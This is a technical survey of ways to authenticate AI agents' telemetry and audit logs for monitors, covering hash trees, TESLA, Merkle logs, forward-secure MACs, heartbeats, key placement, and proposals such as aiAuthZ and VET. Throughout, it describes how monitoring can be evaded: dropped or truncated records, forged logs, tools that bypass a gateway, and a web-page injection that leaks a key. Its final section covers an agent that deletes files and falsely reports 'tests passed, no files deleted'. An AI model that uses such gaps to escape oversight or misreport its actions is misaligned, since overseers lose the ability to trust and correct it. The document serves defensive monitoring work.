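If the signature on this root is valid, message 5 is genuine. The four hashes take 128 bytes. If every message also carries the signature, the monitor can verify any message without the other 15.

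With Ed25519 this adds 192 bytes per message, three times as much as signing each message separately. It saves signing time, which matters only on slow devices. Trees are more useful with ML-DSA-44 if the sender transmits the signature only once per batch. Each message then accounts for 151 bytes of signature and 128 bytes of hashes, which reduces the daily total from 4.2 gigabytes to 482 megabytes. Batches of 64 would reduce it only to about 398 megabytes.

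The sender has to hold each message until the batch is complete. At 20 messages a second, the first of 16 messages waits 750 ms, an undesirable delay for an alarm. The sender can avoid this delay by closing the batch as soon as an alarm occurs, since a tree doesn't need a fixed number of messages.

EMSS (Efficient Multi-chained Stream Signature), which Perrig, Canetti and colleagues published together with TESLA in 2000, lets the sender transmit every message immediately. Each message contains the hashes of several earlier ones, and the sender regularly signs the hashes of the latest messages. The monitor checks the signature, then follows the hashes backwards to verify the earlier messages.

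The extra copies of each hash protect against lost messages. Suppose the network loses 2 per cent of messages at random and the sender signs after every 16. If each hash appears only in the next message, the monitor can trace the signature back to the first message of a batch 74 per cent of the time. If each hash appears in the next two messages, the chain breaks only when two consecutive messages are lost, and the figure rises to over 99 per cent. Networks often lose several messages in a row, so the sender may need to put the copies further apart.

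| Scheme | Bytes per message, Ed25519 | Bytes per message, ML-DSA-44 | Sender must hold messages | Effect of one lost message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign every message | 64 | 2,420 | No | None on other messages |
| Hash chain for a finished stream | 32 | 32 | Until the stream is complete | No later message can be verified |
| Tree of 16, signature in every message | 192 | 2,548 | Up to 750 ms | None on other messages |
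| Tree of 16, signature sent once | 132 | 279 | Up to 750 ms | None, unless it carries the signature |
| EMSS, two hashes per message | 68 | 215 | No | Usually none |

### Forgeries that spoil a batch

Some schemes save space by having the monitor reconstruct a signature from pieces. Park, Chong and Siegel (2002), in *Efficient Multicast Packet Authentication Using Signature Amortization*, encode a batch's hashes and signature so that a receiver can recover them from any sufficiently large subset of the packets, such as any eight of 16. This works well against packet loss, but a single false piece among the eight makes the result useless, and the receiver can't tell which piece was false.

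An attacker can exploit this with a pollution attack. If the attacker sends nine false pieces for every genuine one, the monitor has 10^8 possible combinations for any eight positions in the batch, and only one is entirely genuine. Trying them all would take about 83 minutes at 50 microseconds per signature check.

*Distillation Codes and Applications to DoS Resistant Multicast Authentication* (Karlof et al., 2004) adds a hash-tree path to each piece. The monitor groups pieces by the root their paths lead to and tries to reconstruct each group separately. An attacker can create more groups but can't put a false piece in the genuine one.

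Wong and Lam's tree avoids pollution when every message carries the signature, because the monitor verifies each message on its own. The monitor still has to check a signature for each forgery with a different root, so the tree doesn't stop a signature flood. In Gennaro and Rohatgi's hash chain, the monitor can reject a forgery on arrival by comparing it with the hash from the previous message. An EMSS monitor can identify individual forgeries only after the signature arrives, so an attacker can fill its memory in the meantime.

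### Rewriting a linked log

Linked logs, in which each record contains the hash of the one before it, need a signature on the latest hash or an outside copy of it. Without either, an intruder in the running example could alter a day's log and recompute all its hashes in about two seconds on a 1.6 GHz processor, and the new log would be as consistent as the old one.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested this kind of log by altering records at ten positions among 10,000. Checking the links revealed every reordering, but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last record because no later record contained that record's hash. The simulated attacker apparently left the other hashes unchanged, which a real intruder would have no reason to do. In a separate test, the attacker wrote a different continuation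 of the log with correct hashes. Checking the links revealed none of these ten forgeries, but comparing the log with outside copies revealed them all.

Signing the latest hash stops an intruder who lacks the key from rewriting the records it covers. But that intruder can still delete everything after an older signed hash, and an intruder with the key can sign a new version of the log. An outside copy reveals both, provided the intruder can't change the copy too.

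### Merkle logs

To show that a linked log still contains yesterday's records, the operator must let the auditor recompute every hash since then. A Merkle log arranges all its records in one growing hash tree, so the same check requires far fewer hashes. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, made this design common.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same tree for agent actions. The hash of a record is H(0x00 ‖ record), and the hash of two branches is H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right). The different first bytes prevent an attacker from passing off a pair of hashes inside the tree as a record. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of records to produce a signed checkpoint, also called a signed tree head.

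An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. It consists of the hashes along the path to the root, as in the batch of 16. Zhang measured proofs of 4 hashes (128 bytes) for a log of 10 records and 14 hashes (448 bytes) for a log of 10,000. For a full day's log in the running example, a proof would need at most 21 hashes (672 bytes).

A consistency proof shows that an old log is the beginning of a new one. Suppose an auditor has the root A of a log with four records, and the log has since grown to eight. The operator sends B, the hash covering records 5 to 8. The auditor computes H(0x01 ‖ A ‖ B) and compares it with the new signed root. A match means nobody has changed the first four records. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof grows only with the logarithm of the log's length.

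These proofs don't stop an operator from keeping two logs and showing one to each auditor, because each auditor would still see a log that only grows. But if the auditors compare checkpoints, two different signed roots for the same number of records prove that the operator cheated. The three monitors in the running example could send one another every checkpoint they receive.

### Logs designed for AI agents

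Several proposals from 2026 apply these methods to agents, and they differ mainly in who keeps evidence outside the log. Two are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a linked JSON log for each session, with optional ECDSA P-256 signatures. The closing record contains a hash of all the links, and Sharif recommends storing this hash in a separate append-only system. A session that crashes does not write its own closing record, so someone investigating the crash may have no session hash to compare.

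The draft also handles privacy requests poorly. A deleted record leaves a "tombstone" containing the record's hash, which a verifier uses to accept the broken link. An intruder could therefore erase an incriminating record and label the erasure a privacy deletion. The session hash would still match, because it covers the links and not the records. Verifiers should accept a tombstone only with a new signature from someone authorised to delete records.

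Birkholz and colleagues chose COSE as the signature format for their conversation records. COSE also works with planned transparency services that would register signed statements in an append-only log, giving the auditor evidence from outside the operator's storage.

The PunkGo kernel, Zhang's program for agents on personal computers, lets only one trusted process write to a Merkle log. An agent can't alter the log through that process, but someone with full control of the computer can stop the process and rebuild the entire tree. Zhang excludes this attacker from the design's guarantees. The kernel can export signed checkpoints, but Zhang leaves publishing them elsewhere to future work. The kernel also records what an agent reports about an action without checking whether the report is true.

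The Agent Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues links its records and puts every 100 of them in a hash tree. It then combines each tree's root M_t with the previous result:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

The recorder publishes only R_t and a link to the previous value on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that organisations in a dispute then don't need to have agreed on a trusted intermediary beforehand. They still need an authentic statement of which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and somebody has to keep the records because the blockchain doesn't contain them. An operator can also delay publication to gain time to change the records.

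*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) packages an agent run in a signed "capsule", gets a timestamp for it from an outside service, and adds it to a Merkle log. Independent witnesses also sign the log's checkpoints, to prevent the operator from showing different versions to different auditors. The agent's machine first stores records unsigned, and a separate collector signs them later. The guarantee therefore depends on the recording software and the collector, as well as on the holder of the signing key, who could sign a false capsule undetected.

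### Overhead and live use

| Proposal | Overhead | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail | About 150 characters per record for the link and optional signature (estimate) | Later audit |
| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | One signature per conversation or checkpoint | Later audit |
| PunkGo kernel | 0.7 to 1.3 ms per action | Later audit, with approval of actions as they happen |
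| Agent Flight Recorder | About 27 µs and 240 bytes per event more than plain JSON logging | Disputes between organisations |
| NovaFabric | 76 kB per run on average, and 4.56 s per process in a follow-up study | Later audit |

The Flight Recorder's Python prototype took a median of 47.6 µs and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 µs and 272 bytes for plain logging. It therefore added about 27 µs and 240 bytes, not the 48 µs and 512 bytes given in the abstract. About one event in 100 took around 30 ms because the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction. Most of the test data was synthetic, and only 38 events came from real coding agents.

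In the running example, 100 records accumulate every five seconds, so an intruder could change up to five seconds of records before the recorder publishes their root. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, publishing the roots would cost about $40 a day on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $119,000 on Ethereum itself.

PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second on a desktop computer, 20 times the running example's rate. But its prototype loads every stored hash whenever it adds a record, so it slows down as the log grows. Producing one inclusion proof from a log of 10,000 records, a size the running example would reach in just over eight minutes, took 19 ms. Zhang found a test with 100,000 records impractical.

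Seyedkazemi Ardebili compared 100 agent runs with and without NovaFabric. The mean difference in running time was 3.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −10.5 to 16.9, too wide to establish whether there was any slowdown. In the follow-up study, most of the added time was a fixed 4.56 seconds per process, which is negligible for an hour-long task but not for a ten-second one.

NovaFabric's server accepted about 62 capsules a second no matter how many clients were waiting. The median upload took 2.0 seconds under the lightest load and 20 seconds under the heaviest. The server stored all 41,774 capsules it accepted, so the queue delayed evidence without losing it. These delays are acceptable for an audit, but a monitor that has to stop an agent can't wait for a capsule that the system seals only after the run.

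*Agent Audit Trail* could work faster, since a monitor can check each signed record on arrival. It also requires the recorder to log a refusal before the refused action would have taken place. The record's label doesn't prove this timing, but a live monitor could confirm it by noting when the record arrived. However, Sharif's draft replaces inputs, outputs and tool parameters with hashes to protect privacy. The monitor could see that the agent had called a shell tool, but not whether the command listed files or deleted them. It would need to receive the original text over a separate channel, and could then check that text against the hashes.

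PunkGo can hold an action until a person approves it. This takes about 3 ms of computation plus the time the person takes to decide. But the approval rules run inside the kernel, so this is a local control and doesn't authenticate telemetry to a remote monitor.

### What the EU requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must include events that help identify risks, and must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. For certain biometric identification systems, they must also record the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 19 requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

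Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't require authentication. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it prescribes no cryptographic protection against tampering, so a plain text log could satisfy its wording. Birkholz and colleagues' list of rules on tamper evidence includes the payment card industry's standard and US government cloud requirements, but not the AI Act. An agent that handles card payments may therefore face a stricter rule on log integrity than the Act imposes.

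Sharif and Zhang both give August 2026 as the date when the duty begins, but the EU has since postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classifies by their use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Many agents fall into neither group, so Article 12 does not apply to them.

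### Adding signed checkpoints to TESLA

A sender that uses TESLA can give its monitors lasting proof by also signing checkpoints. It still authenticates each message with a MAC, but once a minute it puts that minute's messages in a hash tree and signs the root. Each checkpoint also contains the hash of the previous one, so a monitor will notice if one is missing.

The tag on the earlier deletion record from 14:03:07 proves nothing to a court on its own. At 14:04:00 the sender signs a root that covers this record, so the auditor can later show the court the record, its inclusion proof and the signed root. The published TESLA key doesn't help a forger here, because a false record leads to a different root, which the forger can't sign.

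The checkpoint can come after the key is public, unlike a timestamp from an outside service. By then the auditor has verified the record with TESLA and only needs to check that the signed root covers it. A minute of the running example contains 1,200 messages, so the inclusion proof takes up to 11 hashes, or 352 bytes. The monitor can compute the proof from the messages it received. If it missed some, the sender can supply their 32-byte hashes. A day's signatures take 92 kilobytes with Ed25519 or 3.5 megabytes with ML-DSA-44.

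A dishonest sender could tag the deletion record, send it to the auditor, and then leave it out of the checkpoint. The auditor would notice within a minute that the root didn't match and could raise an alarm, but couldn't prove the missing record's origin to a court. It also couldn't prove the origin of records from the last minute before a crash. The sender can shorten the time that records go unsigned by signing a checkpoint immediately after any alarm.

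More frequent checkpoints can replace TESLA. The sender can transmit messages immediately and, every half second, sign a list of the hashes of the ten latest messages. The monitor can then verify each message within about half a second plus the network delay, which is slightly faster than with TESLA, and doesn't need a clock bound. Because the hashes are listed separately, the monitor can discard a forged message without rejecting the other nine. Messages remain verifiable even if a queue delays them by an hour, and third parties can also verify every record.

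The lists and signatures would add 66 megabytes a day with Ed25519 and 473 with ML-DSA-44, compared with 62 for TESLA in its usual format. TESLA with signed checkpoints once a minute therefore adds much less data if the signatures have to resist quantum computers, and it lets monitors with little computing power skip most signature checks. For a server with a good connection and no need for post-quantum signatures, signing a list every half second is simpler.

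## Missing messages and compromised senders

A tag can show that a message is genuine only if the message arrives. An attacker can hide a record by dropping it. One who has stolen the sender's key can also replace it with a false record that passes every check.

### Gaps in the sequence

If the sender numbers its messages and includes each number in the data the tag authenticates, the monitor can detect missing messages. For example, if it verifies messages 812 and 815 but nothing in between, two are missing. An attacker can't hide the gap by renumbering message 815, because its tag would no longer match.

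A gap shows how many messages are missing, but not what they contained, so the monitor should have the sender resend them from a local copy. If the network loses 1 per cent of messages, the sender in the running example has to resend about 17,280 a day, which is far too many to treat each gap as an attack. An alarm makes more sense when the sender can't supply a missing record, or when losses rise well above their usual rate. Encryption also helps, because an attacker who can't read the telemetry has to guess from size and timing which message to drop.

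The message count has to continue when the sender restarts. If it began again at 1, the monitor couldn't distinguish a restart from a replay of old messages. The sender can save the counter to disk or begin each run with a signed message that contains a new run number. If the sender sends different records to different monitors, each monitor's stream needs its own count.

A sender can lose records before they reach the network. In stress tests reported in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025), QuickLog2, an earlier secure logging system, lost between 31 and 98 per cent of its records because it couldn't keep up. The sender should therefore number each event when it happens, before the event enters a buffer that might overflow. If it numbers records only as they leave the buffer, lost records leave no gap in the sequence.

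### The missing tail

Sequence numbers reveal a missing message only when a later one arrives. If an attacker drops message 813 and everything after it, the monitor has an unbroken series up to 812 and cannot tell whether the agent has nothing to report or is copying customer files.

Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, point out that a verifier can detect that entries are missing from the end of a log if it has the number of the latest entry, or if entries come at a fixed rate. They considered a fixed rate wasteful, since most logs record events as they happen. Their logging machines had no permanent connection to a trusted server. A telemetry sender normally has one, and it can still record events as they happen if it also sends a heartbeat in every interval that would otherwise be empty.

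Each heartbeat should contain the number of the latest message. If the attacker drops messages 813 to 815 but lets the next heartbeat through, the monitor can see from it that the sender has reached 815. To hide the gap, the attacker has to block the heartbeats as well, and the monitor then notices the silence. Sending a 100-byte heartbeat in every interval would add at most 17 megabytes a day.

### How long to wait before raising an alarm

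Networks lose some heartbeats without any attack, so the monitor shouldn't raise an alarm after a single miss. Suppose a quiet agent's sender transmits one heartbeat every 500 ms and the network loses 1 per cent of them, each independently of the others. The chance of losing four particular heartbeats in a row is

0.01^4 = 0.00000001.

A day has 172,800 intervals, so a rule that raises an alarm after four misses in a row (2 seconds) gives about 0.0017 false alarms per agent a day. A monitor watching 10,000 agents would get about 17 a day. A busy sender like the one in the running example would cause almost none, because the network would have to lose all ten messages in each of the four intervals.

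Real losses tend to come in bursts, for example when a router restarts or a wireless link fades. Suppose the overall loss is still 1 per cent, but after one lost heartbeat the next is lost half the time. A day then has about 864 bursts, and one in eight lasts at least four heartbeats. The same rule gives 108 false alarms per agent a day, or more than a million across 10,000 agents.

| Misses in a row | Silence | False alarms per agent a day, independent losses | False alarms per agent a day, bursts |
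|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 s | 0.17 | 216 |
| 4 | 2 s | 0.0017 | 108 |
| 5 | 2.5 s | 0.000017 | 54 |
| 20 | 10 s | Practically none | 0.0016 |

With these bursts, the monitor has to wait 10 seconds instead of 2 to get as few false alarms as before. An operator should therefore measure how long silences normally last before choosing a threshold, because the average loss rate is a poor guide to their length. Connections that automatically resend lost data need the same measurement, since their losses appear as delays.

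If 10,000 agents share one link and it fails for three seconds, they all fall silent together, and the monitor should report one network fault instead of 10,000 alarms. The monitor still has to check each agent when the link recovers, because an attacker could use a general outage to hide an attack on one of them.

TESLA adds about a second to the wait, because only a verified heartbeat should reset the timer.

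### Responding to silence

If the monitor ignores missing messages, an attacker can cut the connection and leave the agent running unobserved. If it stops the agent as soon as messages go missing, anyone who can interrupt the network can stop any agent. Which mistake is worse depends on the agent's task. A ten-minute pause does little harm to a coding agent's work, but it could be expensive for an agent in the middle of a series of trades.

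A graduated response reduces both risks. After 2 seconds of silence, the monitor could block only actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and large transfers to outside addresses. It could meanwhile try to reach the sender by a second route. After 30 seconds of silence, it could pause the agent and alert a person.

The monitor may not be able to deliver any of these orders, because the fault or attack that blocks telemetry can also block commands to the agent. It is safer for the program that carries out the agent's tool calls to accept risky ones only while it holds an unexpired, authenticated permit from the monitor. If the monitor can't renew the permit, the program stops accepting risky calls. With a ten-second permit, an agent that sends 50 megabytes a second could still send 500 megabytes after the connection failed, but a one-second permit would interrupt legitimate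 work during every short outage.

When the connection returns, the sender should upload the records it stored during the outage. But if an attacker cuts the connection at 14:00, breaks into the sender's machine at 14:05 and restores the connection at 14:10, they have five minutes to edit those records, including the ones of the break-in. Authenticating the records with the sender's current key wouldn't show whether they had been edited, because the attacker has that key too.

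### Keys that only move forward

Forward security, the property that a stolen key doesn't allow undetected changes to older records, protects the stored records from before 14:05. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, build forward-secure MACs from an ordinary MAC and a generator that keeps producing new keys. They apply these MACs to the access logs of computers that an intruder may break into. In its simplest form, the sender and the monitor share a secret key k_0, and the sender computes each new key from the current one:

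k_{i+1} = H(k_i).

The sender then erases k_i. An intruder who steals k_500 can compute k_501 and every later key, but would need to invert H to get k_499. The monitor keeps k_0 in a safe place, so it can compute all the keys and check the whole log. As with TESLA, it is safer to derive a separate key for the tags.

A TESLA sender, by contrast, has to keep the seed or other later keys, which also give a thief all the earlier ones.

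| | Forward-secure keys | TESLA's key chain |
|---|---|---|
| Order of use | The order of computation | The reverse order |
| What the sender must keep | The current key | The seed or other later keys |
| What the monitor starts with | A secret key, k_0 | A public commitment, K_0 |
| Are old keys published? | No | Yes, after the disclosure delay |
| What a thief gets at 09:00 | Every key from 09:00 onwards | Every key for the whole day |

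TESLA's tags can't protect a sender's local copy of its messages, because the old keys become public. A sender can use TESLA for live messages and forward-secure tags for the local copy.

Neither method protects records made after the theft. Forward-secure keys can be worse in this respect because the series has no end. The thief can keep forging records until the sender and monitor agree on a new key, whereas a TESLA chain runs out at midnight. Forward-secure MACs also use shared secrets, so three monitors that don't trust one another need three separate series of keys.

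The sender can update its key after every record or after a fixed period. With half-second periods, an intruder who steals the current key can also change any records already made in that half second. Bellare and Yee's log used periods and, as Ma and Tsudik describe it, ended each one with an entry giving the number of records in it. Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 scheme updates the key after every record, which requires one extra hash computation each time.

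All these schemes depend on the sender erasing its old keys. A backup or a saved copy of a virtual machine can preserve them. If an operator saves the sender's virtual machine at 08:00 and an intruder finds the copy at 14:05, the intruder can rewrite every record since 08:00.

The *secure-logging* documentation for syslog-ng, a widely used logging program, describes an add-on module that provides forward integrity and encryption for system logs.

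### Cutting off the end of a log

Schneier and Kelsey's scheme also links the records. Each entry contains the record M_i, a hash Y_i = H(M_i ‖ Y_{i−1}), and a tag on that hash made with the current key. Suppose an intruder breaks in after record 1,000, and the last ten records show how. The intruder can't alter those records without the keys used to tag them, but can delete them, which is called a truncation attack. The remaining 990 records still have valid hashes and tags.

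The intruder can't continue the log from record 991, because the key for that position no longer exists, so the shortened log has to look as if it stopped there. A live monitor that has already received a heartbeat with the number 1,000 will detect the deletion, but an auditor who sees only the stored file may not.

A related attack works against an auditor who checks only the last tag. The intruder changes old records but leaves the old tags as they are, recomputes all the hashes, and makes new tags from the time of the break-in onwards. The last tag is then correct, so the changes are found only when someone checks every tag. Ma and Tsudik call this delayed detection.

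To prevent truncation, Ma and Tsudik combine all the tags into one:

µ_i = H(µ_{i−1} ‖ MAC(k_i, L_i)).

Here L_i is the latest record and µ_{i−1} is the combined tag for all the records before it. The sender computes µ_i, then erases µ_{i−1}, the record's own tag and the key k_i. An intruder who deletes the last ten of 1,000 records needs µ_990 to make the shorter log look complete, but the sender has erased it and the intruder can't compute it from µ_1000.

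The sender also registers the log's first entry with a trusted server, so an intruder can't delete the whole file and claim it never existed. A closing entry distinguishes a normal end from an interruption. After writing it, the sender erases its last keys so nobody who breaks in later can add entries.

In practice the sender keeps two combined tags, made with separate keys. An auditor who gets the initial key for the first tag can check the log without help. The auditor could also forge that tag, so the trusted server uses the second tag to detect a dishonest auditor. The two tags take almost no space, whereas Schneier and Kelsey's hash and tag add at least 64 bytes to each record, or 111 megabytes a day in the running example.

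*Provable Security of the Ma-Tsudik Forward-Secure Sequential Aggregate MAC Scheme* (Hirose and Shikata, 2019) proves that a slight variant of the scheme is secure under standard assumptions. According to Hirose and Shikata, nobody had analysed the original scheme's security before.

Ma and Tsudik also describe versions with signatures, which anyone can check. The fastest version took 5.55 ms to sign each record on a laptop with a 1.73 GHz processor, so signing the running example's records would take about 11 per cent of one core's time. Checking 10,000 records took 21 seconds, so an auditor would need about an hour to check a full day of the example's records.

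Combined tags are a poor fit for live telemetry because one lost record makes the check fail without showing which record is missing. They work better for the sender's local copy, especially if the sender starts a new combined tag every few minutes.

### Signing records before an intruder can change them

A forward-secure tag protects a record only after the sender has computed the tag. Many logging programs queue records and process them a moment later, so an intruder who quickly gains full control of the machine can change the record of the break-in while it is still in the queue.

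Nitro, a system by Zhao and colleagues, closes this gap by computing the tag inside the operating system's kernel as soon as a program makes a system call, such as opening a file or a network connection. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, checked programs in the kernel, so operators don't have to modify the kernel. Each processor core has its own key and combined tag, which lets the cores work in parallel.

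After each record, Nitro derives three values from its secret state: the next state, the next key and a mask for encrypting the tag. It periodically encrypts the current combined tag and stores it with the records. If someone alters the log, an auditor can use the stored tags to find how much of the beginning is still intact. Encryption is necessary because an intruder who could read an old combined tag could delete the later records and replace the current tag with the old one. Zhao and colleagues show that KennyLoggings, an earlier kernel logging system that stored its tags unencrypted, allowed this attack.

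In seven stress tests with 16 threads, Nitro lost between 0 and 2.17 per cent of its records, while QuickLog2 lost 31 to 98 per cent. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under stress, and 2 to 10 times better in tests based on ordinary software such as a web browser. On their 36-core virtual machines, Nitro kept about 1.2 kilobytes of secret keys and state, compared with 3.2 megabytes for KennyLoggings. Storing less secret data leaves less for an intruder to find through indirect measurements of the machine's memory.

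Redesigning the whole logging system seems to matter more than the choice of MAC. When Zhao and colleagues added the same cryptography to eAudit, a fast but unprotected logging system, it lost 10 to 52 per cent of its records in the same tests. Much of Nitro's improvement came from shorter records, less frequent transfers and separate keys for each core.

None of the tests involved an AI agent. Nitro records system calls, so it would show that an agent's process had opened a file and contacted an outside address, but not which instruction led it to do so. It normally moves records out of the kernel about once a second, and an intruder who shuts down the machine can destroy those still in memory. Even a 2 per cent loss rate matters here, because a combined tag can't show whether a record was lost to an overloaded buffer or deleted.

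### Who should hold the key

Besides using forward-secure keys to limit the damage from a theft, operators can make theft harder by choosing carefully where to store the sender's key. It can be in the agent's own process, in the surrounding software, on a separate host or in a hardware enclave, which is an area of a processor's memory designed so that other programs, including the operating system, can't read it.

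| Where the key is | What an intruder must capture to copy it | What an intruder can do without copying it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The agent, or a tool with the same permissions | Have the agent send false reports |
| The surrounding software | That software's account, or full control of the machine | Give that software false descriptions of actions |
| A separate host | The separate host | Use tools whose calls don't pass through that host |
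| A hardware enclave | The enclave's program, or the processor's protections | Give the enclave false input, or switch it off |

Keeping the key in the agent's process is the weakest choice. An attacker may only need to put an instruction on a web page the agent reads, telling it to print the file that contains the key. Keeping the key in the surrounding software, which passes the agent's tool calls to the operating system, is safer if that software runs under a separate account. The separation gives no protection if the agent can open a command line under the software's account.

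Keeping the authentication key on a separate host protects it even if an intruder takes full control of the agent's machine. But that host must observe the agent's actions directly, or it will authenticate any false records the intruder sends.

An enclave has the same weakness, since it can protect a key and a program but can't check input from a dishonest machine. What it adds is remote attestation, which shows the monitor which program is using the key. The usual procedure is:

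1. The monitor sends the enclave a fresh random number.
2. The enclave creates a key pair for its telemetry and keeps the private key inside.
3. The processor signs the random number, the public key and a hash of the program in the enclave.
4. The monitor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.

The monitor then knows that a particular program on genuine hardware holds the private key, but not whether that program has a flaw. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) says that enclaves also require trust in the hardware manufacturer and remain vulnerable to attacks that extract their keys.

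A TESLA sender in an enclave also needs a trustworthy clock, but enclaves often get the time from the host machine. If the machine's operator sets the clock forward by a minute, the enclave will publish its keys a minute early, and the operator can use them to forge telemetry. A forward-secure sender has a similar problem if the operator can restore an old copy of its saved state, because this brings back erased keys. The monitor can detect the restored state if it stores the latest sequence number.

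### aiAuthZ, a gateway on a separate host

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a single-author preprint from July 2026, describes a gateway that decides whether an agent may make a tool call. The paper is about permission rather than telemetry, but the gateway observes tool calls from a separate host and keeps its own record of them.

Users, not agents, authenticate their messages. Each message carries an HMAC over the user and session identifiers, a hash of the message, a random number and a timestamp. The gateway accepts each random number only once and, by default, rejects messages whose timestamps differ from its own clock by more than 300 seconds. Every tool call must name the latest verified message so the gateway can apply the right user's permissions. The gateway checks the user's role, the details of the call (such as file paths and web addresses) and the number of recent calls.

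The gateway adds each decision to a linked log with sequence numbers. A checking program can distinguish missing records from altered ones. As with other linked logs, the operator has to store the latest hash elsewhere.

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks, running each combination five times. Without the gateway, each model attempted between 0% and 75% of the attacks at least once. The gateway blocked every attempt. Its own processing added at most 0.03 ms per decision, though a network trip to a separate host would normally add much more. The rules reserved the dangerous tools for the owner, and the tests presented the caller as someone else, so the perfect result is little evidence about the models or the gateway's judgement.

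A comparison on nine cases from an earlier study of agent failures is more informative. aiAuthZ blocked all nine, while a version that checked each call's details but not the user's identity blocked four. In the other five, an outsider asked for something the owner could legitimately do. In a separate test with a simulated bank, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, but also one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

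The most important result for telemetry came from tests with two agent programs whose built-in command-line, file and web tools were still switched on. The model used these tools for the sensitive action. Because the call never reached the gateway, the gateway's log would have had no gap. Kodathala recommends a program that looks for overlapping tools, a network on which the gateway is the only exit, and keeping the passwords for outside services on the gateway. The last measure is the strongest, since a tool that bypasses the gateway then can't log in to those services.

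By default, the gateway also only allows or refuses each call, and the agent's machine carries out the allowed ones. The gateway's log therefore shows that the agent was allowed to delete a file, but not whether it did. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards the call to the tool, which would let the gateway record the result too.

### VET and the dishonest operator

A separate host helps against an intruder, but whoever operates both machines can still forge telemetry. This matters to outside auditors and to users of an agent that manages other people's money. VET, by Grigor and colleagues, assumes that the operator may replace the model, change its inputs and invent its outputs.

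VET starts from an Agent Identity Document, which lists the model and tools an agent uses and how to check evidence from each. The document's hash is the agent's identifier. An auditor accepts an output only with evidence that the listed components produced it. Grigor and colleagues tested two ways to get this evidence for models and tools that run on outside services.

A proxy in an enclave can relay each request and attest to the reply. This is fast, but the contents, including any passwords, are unencrypted inside the enclave. The alternative is a notarised TLS transcript, called a Web Proof. The operator's machine and an independent notary must work together to complete the encrypted connection. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange without seeing its contents, and the operator can later reveal selected parts to an auditor.

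These are average times for one call with a 500-byte request and a 1,000-byte reply, for three of the five models they tested:

| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Web Proof, first call | Web Proof, 32nd call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

Web Proofs become slower as a conversation grows because each request repeats the whole conversation so far. Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically less than threefold, but by the 32nd call it was more than threefold for four of the five models. Summarising older parts of the conversation would reduce it. In their trading agent, an authenticated decision took 5.80 seconds with a Web Proof and 4.20 seconds with an enclave proxy. Such delays are acceptable for occasional trades, but would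 noticeably slow an agent that makes hundreds of calls an hour.

VET doesn't guarantee that evidence arrives or is recent. A dishonest operator can hide an output, replay an old one, or run the agent ten times and show only the result it prefers. Grigor and colleagues suggest using trusted timestamps or public random values to prevent replays. A monitor could also require a heartbeat and raise an alarm when evidence is missing. Grigor and colleagues also assume that the notary and the outside services behave honestly, so a Web Proof shows what a service replied, but not whether the reply was correct.

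### Authentic but false reports

Suppose an agent deletes three files from a cloud storage service and reports "tests passed, no files deleted." If the sender holds its key in an enclave, numbers the report correctly and authenticates it on time, the false report passes every check.

An agent can send a false report without being dishonest. It can describe the result of a tool call it never made, or misread an error message as a success.

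The storage service, however, has its own record of the deletions. If the monitor gets that record directly from the service, it can compare the two:

| Agent's telemetry | Service's record | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a call | Contains the same call | The report is probably correct |
| Reports a call | Contains no such call | An invented call, or a delay in the service's record |
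| Reports no call | Contains a call | A hidden action, a stolen password or lost telemetry |
| "No files deleted" | Contains three deletions | A false report, or an error in one of the records |

The monitor can match individual calls if the program that makes them attaches a random identifier that the service stores. Matching by time is less reliable, because clocks differ and an agent may make many similar calls within a second. Each agent also needs its own account with the service. If ten agents share a password, the monitor can't tell which of them deleted the files.

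The monitor can also check the telemetry against the service's request count. If the service numbers each account's requests and has reached 814, but the telemetry contains only 812, two calls are missing. The sender's own sequence numbers wouldn't show this gap if the sender never recorded those calls.

The two records have to be independent. An intruder who controls the agent's machine can also falsify a service record that reaches the monitor through that machine, unless the service signs it or the operator supplies something like a Web Proof. The monitor could instead have a read-only account with each service and request the records itself. A support ticket marked "resolved" still adds no independent evidence if the agent marked it.

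Some claims leave no record with an outside service. To check "tests passed", the monitor can run the tests again on another machine, but repeating all of an agent's work would be expensive. If it checks a random 5 per cent of claims, it will catch at least one of n false ones with probability

1 − 0.95^n.

A monitor that checks a random 5 per cent of claims has a 90 per cent chance of catching an agent that makes 45 false claims, but only a 5 per cent chance of catching one that makes a single false claim. The monitor should therefore check every claim with serious consequences and sample the rest. It should choose the sample after the reports arrive, so that the agent can't know which claims the monitor will check.

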